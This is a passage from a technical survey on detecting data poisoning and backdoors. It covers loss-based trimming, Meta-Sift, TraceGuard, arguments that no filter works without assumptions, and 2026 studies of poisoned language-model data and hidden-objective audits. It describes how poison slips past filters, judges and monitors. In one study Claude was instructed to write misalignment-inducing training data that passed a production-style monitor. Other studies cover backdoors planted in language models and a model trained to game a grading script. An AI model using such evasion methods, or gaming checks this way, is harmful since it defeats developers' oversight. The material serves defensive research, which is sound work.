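The early-loss column shows the same conflict over high and low losses. A cat labelled "dog" has no trigger to explain its label, so its loss stays high, and a rule designed for backdoors selects high-loss images as clean. The selection was therefore only 69.0 percent clean, against 83.3 percent for a random draw. In another test, Zeng and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 20 percent of the images. The early-loss selection then contained about 4.5 times as many wrong labels as a random draw, so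 roughly 90 percent of it was mislabelled. Ordinary trimming would probably have done much better, because it keeps low-loss images.

Ranking examples by early loss did no better than chance against BadNets. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that networks can be slow to learn a small patch. The result also shows how much Anti-Backdoor Learning depends on its threshold, which this simpler ranking lacks.

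### Meta-Sift's held-out loss

Zeng and colleagues propose Meta-Sift, which uses loss differently. A model trained only on clean data should have high loss on poisoned data, because its training data didn't include the trigger or the wrong labels. So they look for the split of the dataset for which a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other.

Let D be the whole dataset, B the part used for training and L(θ, z) the loss of example z under a model with weights θ. The problem has two levels:

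- For any B, let θ(B) be the weights that minimise the sum of L(θ, z) over the examples in B.
- Choose B to maximise the sum of L(θ(B), z) over the examples outside B.

B must contain the same number of examples from each class and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the dataset, where ε is now an upper limit on the fraction that is contaminated. If the defender knows only that most of the data is clean, ε is 50 percent.

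In the eight-point example, suppose B must contain six points. If B holds the six clean points, the fitted line is y = x and it misses both poisoned points by 12, so the sum of squared errors outside B is 288. No other choice of six points gives more than about 37, so choosing B to maximize this sum finds the correct split.

However, this works only if the training part excludes all the poison at once. If it excludes only one of the two poisoned points, the other still pulls the line to within 2.3 of the excluded point. For the same reason, ordinary cross-validation would not expose a backdoor. A random half of a dataset with 250 poisoned images would contain about 125 of them, perhaps enough to teach the model the trigger.

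#### From a split to weights

Trying every split of 50,000 images is impossible, so Zeng and colleagues replace the choice between "in" and "out" with a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1. The problem becomes

maximise Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ(v), zᵢ), where θ(v) minimises Σ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ).

An example with a weight of 1 belongs entirely to the training part, and one with a weight of 0 belongs entirely to the other part. A small second network is trained to take an example's loss and return its weight, which avoids adjusting 50,000 separate weights.

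The procedure starts with one ordinary epoch on all the data. Then, for each batch in a second epoch, it

1. makes a trial update of the main model using the current weights,
2. measures how the trial changes the objective, using only some of the model's layers to save time,
3. adjusts the small network accordingly, and
4. updates the main model properly with the new weights.

Zeng and colleagues repeat this five times from different random starts. They also make randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. They then average the weights the five runs give these copies and select the highest-weighted images in each class.

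The practical method is much closer to early loss than the original idea suggests. The small network takes only the loss as input, so two images with the same loss get the same weight. The main model makes two passes through the data, and the first includes every image, so no loss is held out. The method differs from a simple early-loss ranking mainly in learning how to turn losses into weights and in averaging over several models and altered copies.

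The altered copies may help against small triggers because a crop or a blur can damage the trigger patch, leaving an image whose label looks wrong. This is an inference, though, and adding the same alterations to the other rankings did not make them reliable.

#### Results and assumptions

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 poison-free images in all 12 attack settings on CIFAR-10. It did the same on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Each CIFAR-10 selection took about 500 seconds, compared with more than 5,400 for the three rankings that need a fully trained network. Defences that require clean data worked about as well with these selections as with images known to be clean.

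The 100 percent figure is based on fewer images than it seems, because in the attacks with a single target class, only the 100 images selected from that class could be poisoned, and Zeng and colleagues ran each test only three times. Purity also falls as more images are selected. When the attacker had changed labels in the traffic sign data, they could select about 4,000 clean images, or 10 percent of the data. Against Narcissus, purity stayed high only up to about 2,000 images.

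Zeng and colleagues tested two attacks designed for Meta-Sift. One altered the poisoned images to minimize their loss under a model trained on clean data. The other altered them to get high weights from already trained copies of Meta-Sift. Some poisoned images rose in the ranking, but none reached the top 1,000. However, the second attack did not adapt to the new copies that the defender then trained on the altered data. A more determined attacker could adjust the poison each time the defender retrains. Zeng and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, and they leave open whether a practical attack exists.

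The method assumes that most examples in each class are clean and that poisoning shifts the data enough to raise the loss of a model trained on clean examples. The second assumption is reasonable when poisoned examples have wrong labels, but weaker when they are slightly altered pictures with correct labels, because such a model may classify those easily. Zeng and colleagues argue that every attack must shift the data somehow, but that shift need not produce a high loss.

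Like trimming, the split could also leave out an unusual group of clean examples, such as the galaxies in the sky survey. That might be acceptable for a small reference set.

#### How the split differs from trimming

Trimmed likelihood selects the subset with the smallest training loss, while Meta-Sift searches for the training subset that gives the largest loss on the held-out points. In the eight-point example, solving either objective exactly selects the six clean points.

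Trimming by training loss and selecting by held-out loss can give different results when the model is flexible. If a large neural network can fit almost any subset of the data, its training loss will be low on nearly all of them, so trimming has no basis for choosing among them. The loss on examples outside the subset can still vary, because the network has not trained on them. This is the strongest theoretical reason to prefer held-out loss for neural networks.

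Trimming has proven guarantees, at least for simple models, while Meta-Sift has nothing comparable. Meta-Sift approximates its objective in several steps, and it stops early partly to keep most examples' weights high, instead of enforcing the required size of B directly.

### Combining several signals

If the best signal changes with the attack, a defender could use more than one. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, start with early loss and then refine the result. They argue that a single ranking by loss makes mistakes because some poisoned images have high losses and some classes have higher average losses than others.

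Their method first applies the threshold from Anti-Backdoor Learning. It takes the 1 percent of images with the lowest losses as probable poison and the 20 percent with the highest losses as probably clean. (Trimming would do the opposite.) It then looks inside the network for channels, or groups of internal values, that respond much more strongly to the probable poison. For each channel it computes

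(largest value among the probable poison) − (mean + 3 standard deviations among the probably clean images).

The method sums each image's values in the channels with the largest differences and divides all the images into two groups by their totals. It adds the group it classifies as clean to the earlier clean set and repeats the process eight times. A larger clean set gives a better estimate of normal values, which improves the choice of channels.

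Chen and colleagues report that, across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the method found 99.95 percent of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.06 percent of the clean ones. If 5 percent of the images were poisoned, it would miss about one of the 2,500 poisoned images and discard about 29 clean ones.

The method can tolerate some clean images in the first 1 percent because it uses the largest value in that group, not the average. But it needs some poison there. If the early-loss step selected only clean images, as it did for Wu and colleagues with 5 percent poison, the later steps would have no example of the backdoor to learn from. Chen and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the data contains poison. The method always divides the images into two groups, so it would presumably flag some images even in clean data.

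Two more recent methods use a separate model. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) compares the predictions of a classifier that may have a backdoor with those of CLIP, a public model trained on images and captions. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters collections of images and text before training, using fixed CLIP models to measure similarity, and does not use training loss.

TraceGuard calculates six features for each image and its caption. One is how closely the caption matches those of similar images. Another is how often a phrase appears in the whole collection, and a third is whether removing a phrase makes the caption fit better with those of similar images. The idea is that poisoned examples must reinforce one another to change a model, which leaves repeated patterns in the collection even if each example looks normal on its own.

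Here too, the best single feature depended on the attack. Comparing neighbours among the images with neighbours among the captions found 90 percent of the poison in one attack, and phrase frequency found all of it in another. In a third, no feature found more than 28 percent.

TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many place each example in the most suspicious 10 percent. It uses these counts to decide how much to remove, then looks for uncommon phrases that the suspicious examples share. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of the clean ones. The competing filter that removed the most poison removed 46.9 percent of it and 23.0 percent of the clean data.

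How a defender combines the rankings strongly affects how often attacks succeed. When Li, Xiao and colleagues averaged the six features' rankings and removed as many examples as the full method does, five attacks still succeeded between 24 and 100 percent of the time. With the full method, none succeeded more than 3.2 percent of the time. An average can hide a strong signal in one feature if the other five look normal.

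High recall did not always stop an attack. In one attack, TraceGuard removed 91 percent of the poison, but the attack's success rate after training was 94.0 percent, slightly higher than the 93.1 percent without any filter. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the poison TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79 percent, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6 percent.

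An attacker who knew how TraceGuard worked could also weaken it. In one attack, using two alternative wordings of the text reduced the share of poison that TraceGuard found from 100 to 13 percent and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6 to 16.5 percent. In another, changing both the images and the text hid almost all the poison, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without a filter from 87 to 8 percent.

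TraceGuard also removed between 5 and 20 percent of the examples from collections that contained no poison. Like Anti-Backdoor Learning, it had difficulty when few examples were poisoned. For one attack that it stopped at higher poisoning rates, it missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5 percent.

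## The argument that no filter works without assumptions about the data

Every signal described so far works against some attacks and fails against others. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that better engineering can't remove this limitation. Without some knowledge of how clean data are distributed, a defender can't tell a planted trigger from a rare natural feature.

### Hats and tennis balls

The guarantees in robust statistics depend on assumptions about the clean data. The proofs for trimmed regression, for example, assume that the clean inputs are evenly spread and that extreme noise is rare. Researchers have almost no formal description of this kind for collections of photographs.

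Khaddaj and colleagues show why this matters with a backdoor that uses hats as its trigger. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Yet nothing in the altered training set is false, since each picture shows a cat, has the right label and contains an object that people do put on cats.

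Their other example needs no tampering with the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball". They cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to a picture makes a model more likely to call it a deer. An attacker can use either weakness just like a backdoor, but the training set contains no poisoned examples for a filter to find.

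The hat example leads to a simple proof. Suppose a photographer uploads 500 genuine pictures of cats in hats in one case, and an attacker produces exactly the same 500 files in another. Any filter that uses only the training set must give the same result in both cases, so it either discards the photographer's pictures or keeps the attacker's poison. More computing power or a lower contamination fraction would not help.

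### Four assumptions and how attackers break them

A filter that works must therefore rely on some assumption about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by these assumptions, which their designers often leave unstated.

Many defences, including the spectral score that Zeng and colleagues tested, assume that poisoned and clean examples are separated in the network's internal representation. An attacker who knows about the defence can design poisoned examples whose representations overlap with those of clean ones.

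Other defences assume that the trigger has a particular form, such as a small total change to the image. An attacker can get past them with a trigger that doesn't have that form but is still hard to recognise as a trigger, such as a hat.

The defence Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL) assumes that training a model on poisoned examples never improves its accuracy on clean ones. This is plausible for a picture of a horse labelled "dog". But a clean-label attack may use a picture of a dog labelled "dog", and a model can learn something true about dogs from it.

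The last group of defences assumes that the features needed for good accuracy all appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. A defender can then train models on separate parts of the data and combine them, so that a limited number of poisoned examples provably can't change the result. But many useful features are rare, so the model can stay accurate only if the proofs are limited to small numbers of poisoned examples.

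### The trigger as the strongest feature

Since a defender has to assume something about the data, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, which ties the assumption to the success of the attack.

They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Its support is the set of training examples that have it. To define its strength, they consider many models, each trained on a random subset of the data. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with the feature, over models that trained on exactly k examples with the feature but not on the example in question. (The output measures how strongly the model favours the recorded label.) The strength at k is

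s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the gain from one more example with the feature. One more picture of a rare dog breed makes a model much better at recognising that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little.

The eight-point regression example behaves similarly if one measures the error at (12,0) instead of the output. With no poisoned points, the fitted line misses (12,0) by 12. With one, two and three poisoned points, it misses by 2.3, 1.25 and 0.9. The first poisoned point reduces the error by 9.7, the second by 1.0 and the third by 0.4, so the strength is large at first and soon falls close to zero.

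A successful backdoor must be strong for some value of k. The model doesn't give the attacker's label to inputs with the trigger when it is trained without poison, but does when it is trained on all p poisoned examples, so g(0) is low, g(p) is high, and g must rise steeply somewhere in between. But a defender who trains on random halves of the data measures the strength at about k = p/2, and g may rise steeply elsewhere.

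This happened in one of their eight tests on CIFAR-10. With 5 percent of the images poisoned, a random half contains about 1,250 poisoned images, so many that adding one more made no difference. A randomly chosen poisoned image had only a 61 percent chance of ranking above a randomly chosen clean one. When the researchers trained on random subsets of 30 percent instead, that chance rose to 99 percent. They found the cause by looking at how the model's output on the poisoned images changed, which a real defender couldn't do without already knowing which images were poisoned.

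A defender also has to find the trigger's support without knowing the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues train 100,000 models on random subsets and, for each image, fit a linear formula that predicts the models' output on it from which training images they saw. Each training image gets a weight in the formula. The strength of a feature is then roughly

(average weight of images in the support) − (average weight of all other images),

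averaged over the formulas for the images in the support. The method looks for the set of images that raise one another's outputs the most. If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the linear formulas are accurate enough, this set is provably the poisoned images. The exact search is NP-hard, so in practice they run a greedy search from 1,000 random starts for each of several set sizes. They score each image by how often it appears in the results, remove the top 10 percent (20 percent in the difficult test) and retrain.

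The table shows percentage accuracy on test images to which the researchers had added the trigger. A low figure means the attack works.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poison | No defence | Spectral score | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, version A | 1.5% | 19.9 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Wrong label, version A | 5% | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Wrong label, version B | 1.5% | 49.6 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
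| Wrong label, version B | 5% | 10.7 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Correct label, image altered to be harder to classify | 1.5% | 75.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Correct label, image altered to be harder to classify | 5% | 41.9 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Correct label, trigger only | 5% | 71.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| Correct label, trigger only | 10% | 52.1 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The strongest-feature method worked against all eight attacks, but ISPL did slightly better against six of them. ISPL lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the strongest-feature method. When 1.5 percent of the images are poisoned, removing the top 10 percent discards at least 4,250 clean ones. The strongest-feature method's main advantage was against trigger-only attacks with correct labels, where ISPL's assumption is weakest.

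The method would presumably also flag something in a clean dataset, since every dataset has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the planted one. That makes sense if the only aim is to stop attackers from exploiting the model, but a defender who removed the pictures of tennis balls would also lose the model's ability to recognise tennis balls.

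### What the argument leaves standing

The proof with the cats in hats is about where the pictures came from, which a defender doesn't always need to know. The photographer's files and the attacker's files produce the same model, with the same vulnerability to hats. A defender who only wants a sound model could treat both cases alike, perhaps by adding pictures of other animals in hats. One who wants a small clean subset could leave out every cat in a hat without losing much. The argument is most serious for a defender who wants to find all the poison while keeping unusual clean examples.

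The argument also rules out only a universal filter. A filter whose assumption holds for a particular attack can work very well against that attack, as ISPL did in most of these tests.

Trimming by loss assumes that one model fits the clean majority well and fits the poisoned examples badly. This is close to ISPL's assumption, with an upper limit on ε added, and closely related to Meta-Sift's assumption about how poisoning shifts the data. A picture of a horse with a red square, labelled "dog", satisfies the assumption if the search finds a model that still classifies the picture as a horse. A picture of a cat in a hat, labelled "cat", violates it because any model that has learned what cats look like will give the picture a low loss.

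The training set can't show whether such an assumption is true, but how the data were collected can make it more or less plausible. If contributors write their own labels, as in the vendor's half of the news data, many of the easiest attacks will use labels that contradict the clean articles. In malware detection, where antivirus tools supply the labels, an attacker is more likely to submit poison with accurate labels, and loss then gives trimming much less information for finding it.

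### Language-model data that passes inspection

For text, defenders often inspect the content without using the model, looking for strange words, harmful advice or anything else out of place. Several studies from 2026 describe poisoned text that looks ordinary.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom in four language models by training them on short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests. They then asked each model 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite …" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

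They tested 11 defences that act on the data, counting a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each came in two versions, one for a defender who knew nothing about the attack and one for a defender who knew everything. The informed judge received a description of the attack and its target, and the informed word-frequency filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset. Another defence had a different model paraphrase every answer. Four more looked for outliers in numerical representations of the text. The last defence was a classifier trained on labelled samples of clean data and of the poison for all four targets.

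No version of the judge or the word-frequency filter caught more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, and the uninformed versions flagged about the same share of a clean dataset. The same filters caught every poisoned example in an older attack that used a strange word as its trigger. The classifier chose the right one of five categories only about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after the four most informative treatments.

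| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 | 56 |
| Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 | 36 |

Paraphrasing cut the figure for Reagan by more than two thirds, and the classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but no defence worked reliably across targets. Draganov and colleagues call the effects of paraphrasing and the informed judge marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points mean little.

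These results are limited evidence about trimming, because the main datasets were wholly poisoned and none of the 11 defences used training loss. Without a clean majority in the data, the four outlier detectors could not have succeeded. The failures of the judge, the word-frequency filter and the classifier are more informative, since none of these needs a clean majority.

In tests on mixed data, Draganov and colleagues also found that the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples and not on their number, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors planted in pretraining. If only the share matters, an attacker who controls 1 percent of the data would probably achieve little this way, and the attack is weakest when trimming's requirement of a clean majority is easiest to meet. In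 another test, a mixture of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples planted a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. Trimming also has no guarantee when half the data is poisoned.

Detectors that read the text can fail even when a large majority of the data is clean. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 benign ones, so about 2 percent of the data was poisoned. The poison made the trained model more likely to reveal questions that other people had contributed. For one model, the share of questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4 to 8.4 percent.

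Three anomaly detectors were each applied to the instructions, the responses and the two together, making nine settings. Five found none of the poison. The best found 39 percent of it, and 37 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another found 40 percent, but only 2 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, no better than picking at random. A language-model judge found 4 percent of the poison, and about 2 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The poisoned examples were ordinary questions and answers on the right subject, so little distinguished them from clean ones.

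Filters that developers already apply to web text don't help much either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planted comments on real web pages and ran them through standard filters for language and quality. About 5.5 percent of the pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2 percent of those with ordinary comments. Rewriting the text with a model, another common step, removed the less natural kinds of poison but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. These filters weren't designed to find poison, so the results show only that they give little incidental protection.

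Screens designed to find harmful content can miss it too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of training on false statements, compared two versions of the same false material. Only one version made the model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Two automated screens flagged at most 2.25 percent of either version, but 76 to 99 percent of openly bad medical and financial advice. The two versions differed in wording, but nothing in the wording marked one of them as dangerous.

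A determined attacker can also test attempts against the filter. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could test its attempts against the monitor, and given enough of them it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, the setup resembles that of Koh and colleagues, whose attacks also succeeded because they took the filter into account.

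### When harm depends on the combination

A screen that judges examples one at a time can judge each one correctly and still miss a problem with the dataset as a whole. The researcher Owain Evans and his team added 90 biographical facts about one person to a model's training data. Each fact was innocuous, such as a favourite composer or soup, but together they pointed to Hitler. After training, the model began to identify as him.

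Draganov and colleagues' informed judge and word-frequency filter both caught every poisoned example in a dataset of this kind, although a summary of the interview describes such data as able to pass a very thorough safety audit. A defender who knows which combination to look for can find it, but a dataset of any size contains far too many possible combinations to check them all.

An example can also be right in its own setting but teach behavior that is harmful in another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines whether a model that learns to share open-source code freely will also share the private data of an app's users. A language-model judge first removed any training examples that were themselves misaligned.

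In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned data that has little effect until someone adds clean data. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network misread only 9.8 percent of new patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 percent. For new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch, it was at most 0.3 percent.

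In the poisoned images, the digits 0 to 4 and the patch always appear together, so the network can fit the wrong labels by learning that those digits are 7s. The clean images rule out that explanation, leaving only the patch to explain the wrong labels. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2 percent, because those images don't help distinguish between the two explanations.

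Language models behaved similarly. The researchers fine-tuned one on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird's name and gets one that is no longer in use. When Michael then asked it general questions, it took on a nineteenth-century persona in 8 percent of its answers. After the researchers added 20,000 examples to the training data in which other users get current names, this rose to 72 percent. In another experiment, each poisoned example paired an answer that games a grading script with a prompt asking for such an answer. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under that prompt, close to the 4.3 percent for a model without this training. Mixing in clean examples raised the figure to 15.7 percent, though the model behaved normally under an ordinary prompt.

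Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a penalised linear regression that has one input for the task and one for the trigger. With nₚ poisoned and n꜀ clean examples, the share of the unwanted trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty discourages the model from using the task and the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3 percent when there is no clean data. If q = 1, L is 63 percent after 5,000 clean examples and 76 percent after 100,000. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3 percent.

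In this formula, removing poison always lowers L, so filtering can still help, but the result is a reason not to judge a batch of data by itself. The team with the news articles might fine-tune a test model on the vendor's articles alone, find nothing wrong and then create the backdoor by adding the articles from the web. The formula doesn't cover every case, since one of the language models learned a trait from poison alone once there were enough poisoned examples. The experiments used only small models and poison that the researchers made themselves, and they did not test pretraining.

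Dilution had the opposite effect in *Phantom Transfer*, but the paper's mixed-data test of the share of poison used no trigger. Clean data could only weaken the preference in that test, because the model had no trigger to attach it to.

Loss is less vulnerable to this problem than a content screen, because it depends on a model fitted to the other examples. It would probably work well in the digit experiment, because the network could already recognise digits, so a 3 with a patch and the label "7" would have a high loss at the start of fine-tuning. The birds are harder, because a rare but genuine bird name may have a high loss whether or not it is poisoned. A more basic difficulty is that loss measures how well the model fits a training example, whereas the harm appears in answers to other questions. None of the bird examples contains a nineteenth-century opinion, so ranking them by loss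 cannot show whether the model will start to produce one. The strength measure of Khaddaj and colleagues accounts for how examples reinforce one another, but it too uses only the model's output on training examples.

### Provenance records and audits of the trained model

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where the data came from with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model. Provenance records add the information that is missing in the hat argument. If all 500 cats in hats came from one new account, a defender has a reason to distrust them that isn't in the pictures. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies an example's source, such as a template or a tag, before mixing data from several sources. They haven't tested this, but in one set of experiments, removing the users' names from every example eliminated the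 backdoor in all nine settings.

Provenance is of limited use on the open web because a page's address doesn't always show who wrote its content. Graf and colleagues studied poisoned comments planted on other people's pages, and the expired domains in LAION-400M posed a similar problem.

An audit looks for harm in the trained model itself, so it doesn't need to identify the examples that caused the harm. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. Three teams found it, using techniques that included studying the model's internal workings, provoking it to behave in revealing ways and analysing its training data.

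In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues audited models by asking them about their preferences. A judge flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary Reagan attack, but also in 30 percent of tests of a clean model. Direct questioning did much worse against the backdoored models, which show the preference only when a prompt contains the trigger. An automated auditing tool called Petri barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

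Auditing methods are still developing quickly. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a 2026 benchmark of 56 language models with implanted behaviours, which lets researchers compare methods against known answers. It also describes a technique that trains a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning. A defender who finds a backdoor through auditing still has to remove it, and a clean reference set would again be useful for that.

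## What a loss filter keeps when poison lies inside the bulk

Several of the failures described so far began when poison distorted the model. Even if the defender knew the true model, so that a clean example's residual was only noise, some poison would still pass the filter because it fits that model as well as clean data do. The first disagreement between supporters and critics of trimming is over whether this remaining poison matters.

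Let f_c(r) be the density of the clean residuals, meaning how thickly they are spread around the value r, and let f_p(r) be the density of the poisoned ones. If the defender keeps every example with a residual between −t and t, and t is small, then the clean examples kept are roughly 2t(1 − ε)f_c(0) of the whole dataset and the poisoned ones 2tεf_p(0). The factor 2t cancels, so as the selection gets stricter, the poisoned share of the kept set tends to

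εf_p(0) / [(1 − ε)f_c(0) + εf_p(0)].

The relation is simpler in terms of odds. When ε is 10 percent, the odds that a random example is poisoned are 1 to 9. Even the strictest selection only multiplies those odds by f_p(0)/f_c(0). The defender can therefore get from 10 percent poison to 0.1 percent only if the density of poisoned residuals near zero is at most 1/111 that of clean ones.

The table applies this to an invented dataset with 10 percent poison, in which clean residuals are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It shows the percentage of kept examples that are poisoned.

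| Poisoned residuals (normal) | Best 80% kept | Best 50% kept | Best 10% kept | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 12.3 | 15.8 | 18.1 | 18.2 |

With a mean of 3, the filter removes more than 92 percent of the poison when it keeps 80 percent of the data. But in a dataset of 100,000 examples, about 750 poisoned ones remain, three times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. With a mean of 1, the filter keeps 62 percent of the poison, and throwing away nearly all the data barely helps.

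In the last row, stricter selection raises the share of poison in the data that is kept. The poisoned examples fit the true model better than clean ones do, so they are concentrated among the examples with the lowest loss. An attacker could produce such data by recording what a good model would predict, while honest contributors record measurements with ordinary errors. A defender who knew this had happened should discard the best-fitting examples. Keeping only examples with residuals between 1 and 2 in size would leave a dataset that is 1.8 percent poison.

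The limit also comes from ranking by loss, which ignores whether a residual is positive or negative. In the first row, the attacker pushed the outputs upwards. Keeping only residuals between −2 and −1 would leave 1.7 percent poison, far below the 6.3 percent that filtering by loss can reach. But the defender would have to know which way the attacker pushed the outputs.

### Estimating how much poison the bulk hides

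Geneticists face a similar problem when they test thousands of genes at once and most have no effect. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) treats the test scores as a mixture of two groups, null (no effect) and non-null. The probability that a gene with a given score is null has the same form as the retained-poison formula.

One of Efron's examples compares the activity of 6,033 genes in 50 healthy men and 52 men with prostate cancer. The model's estimate was that 93 percent of the genes were null, meaning that they don't differ between the two groups, which leaves about 422 that do. But only 51 genes had an estimated chance of being null of 20 percent or less. Most of the other genes that differ had scores at which null genes were more common. Efron expects that repeating the study would give a list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first.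 So we can sometimes estimate how many cases are hidden without being able to identify them.

A defender would find even that number useful, but it depends on what Efron calls the zero assumption, that most scores near zero come from null genes. For poisoning, that would mean the best-fitting examples are mostly clean, which is what the defender wants to check. Efron points out that if the null density is unknown, the data can't determine the two groups. In the last row of the table, the clean and poisoned residuals together form a single smooth peak, slightly sharper than a normal curve, and clean data could have that shape too. In an HIV study Efron also uses as an example, the central peak had a standard deviation of about 0.75 instead of the theoretical 1, and correlation between genes was a believable cause.

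In *Interpretation of local false discovery rates under the zero assumption*, Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh (2024) simulated 10,000 observations in which every effect was slightly different from zero, so the true chance of being null was zero for each. Three widely used software packages gave estimates far from zero. Xiang and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate this chance for every symmetric distribution of effects, however large the sample, because noise makes a tiny effect look like no effect. Further assumptions can solve the problem. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026), for instance, relies on the intuition that non-null cases tend to be more spread out than null ones. This assumption is reasonable for genetic data, but an attacker can deliberately violate it.

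### When trimming is the best method

*A model where the Least Trimmed Squares estimator is maximum likelihood* (Berenguer-Rico, Johansen and Nielsen, 2021) describes the opposite case, in which no poison lies inside the bulk. It presents a model of the data for which LTS is the ideal method. In this model, h good errors come from a normal distribution, and every outlier's error falls outside the range of those h errors. The outliers may otherwise follow any distributions, with a different one for each.

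Because each outlier can have its own distribution, the model can fit every outlier perfectly, whichever points are called outliers. Only the likelihood of the good points therefore helps to choose between divisions of the data. That likelihood is highest when the good points' residual variance is smallest, so LTS maximizes it by finding the h points with the smallest residual variance. For estimating a mean, Berenguer-Rico and colleagues prove that in large samples LTS is as accurate as if the good points were known. They expect the same for regression but have not proved it. Their estimate of the mean can tolerate more outliers than good points, provided the outliers are suitably spread out.

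The assumption that outliers do not overlap with the good points is essential. Simulations with 20 percent contamination used tests that should reject the true hypothesis, that the mean was zero, 5 percent of the time. When a clear gap separated the outliers from the good points, the test based on the no-overlap model rejected it in 5.0 percent of samples of 1,600 points. A second set of outliers came from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which overlaps heavily with the good points. With these outliers, the usual LTS test, including its standard correction for trimming, rejected the true hypothesis in 6 percent of samples of 25 points, 12 percent of samples of 100, 37 percent of samples of 400 and 94 percent of samples of 1,600.

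The test gets worse with more data because the estimate converges to the wrong value. For this mixture, the LTS estimate of the mean approaches about 0.17, whereas the ordinary mean approaches 0.40. Trimming removes more than half of the error, but extra data doesn't remove the rest and makes the defender more confident in the wrong estimate.

### Why a high breakdown value does not prevent bias or wrong labels

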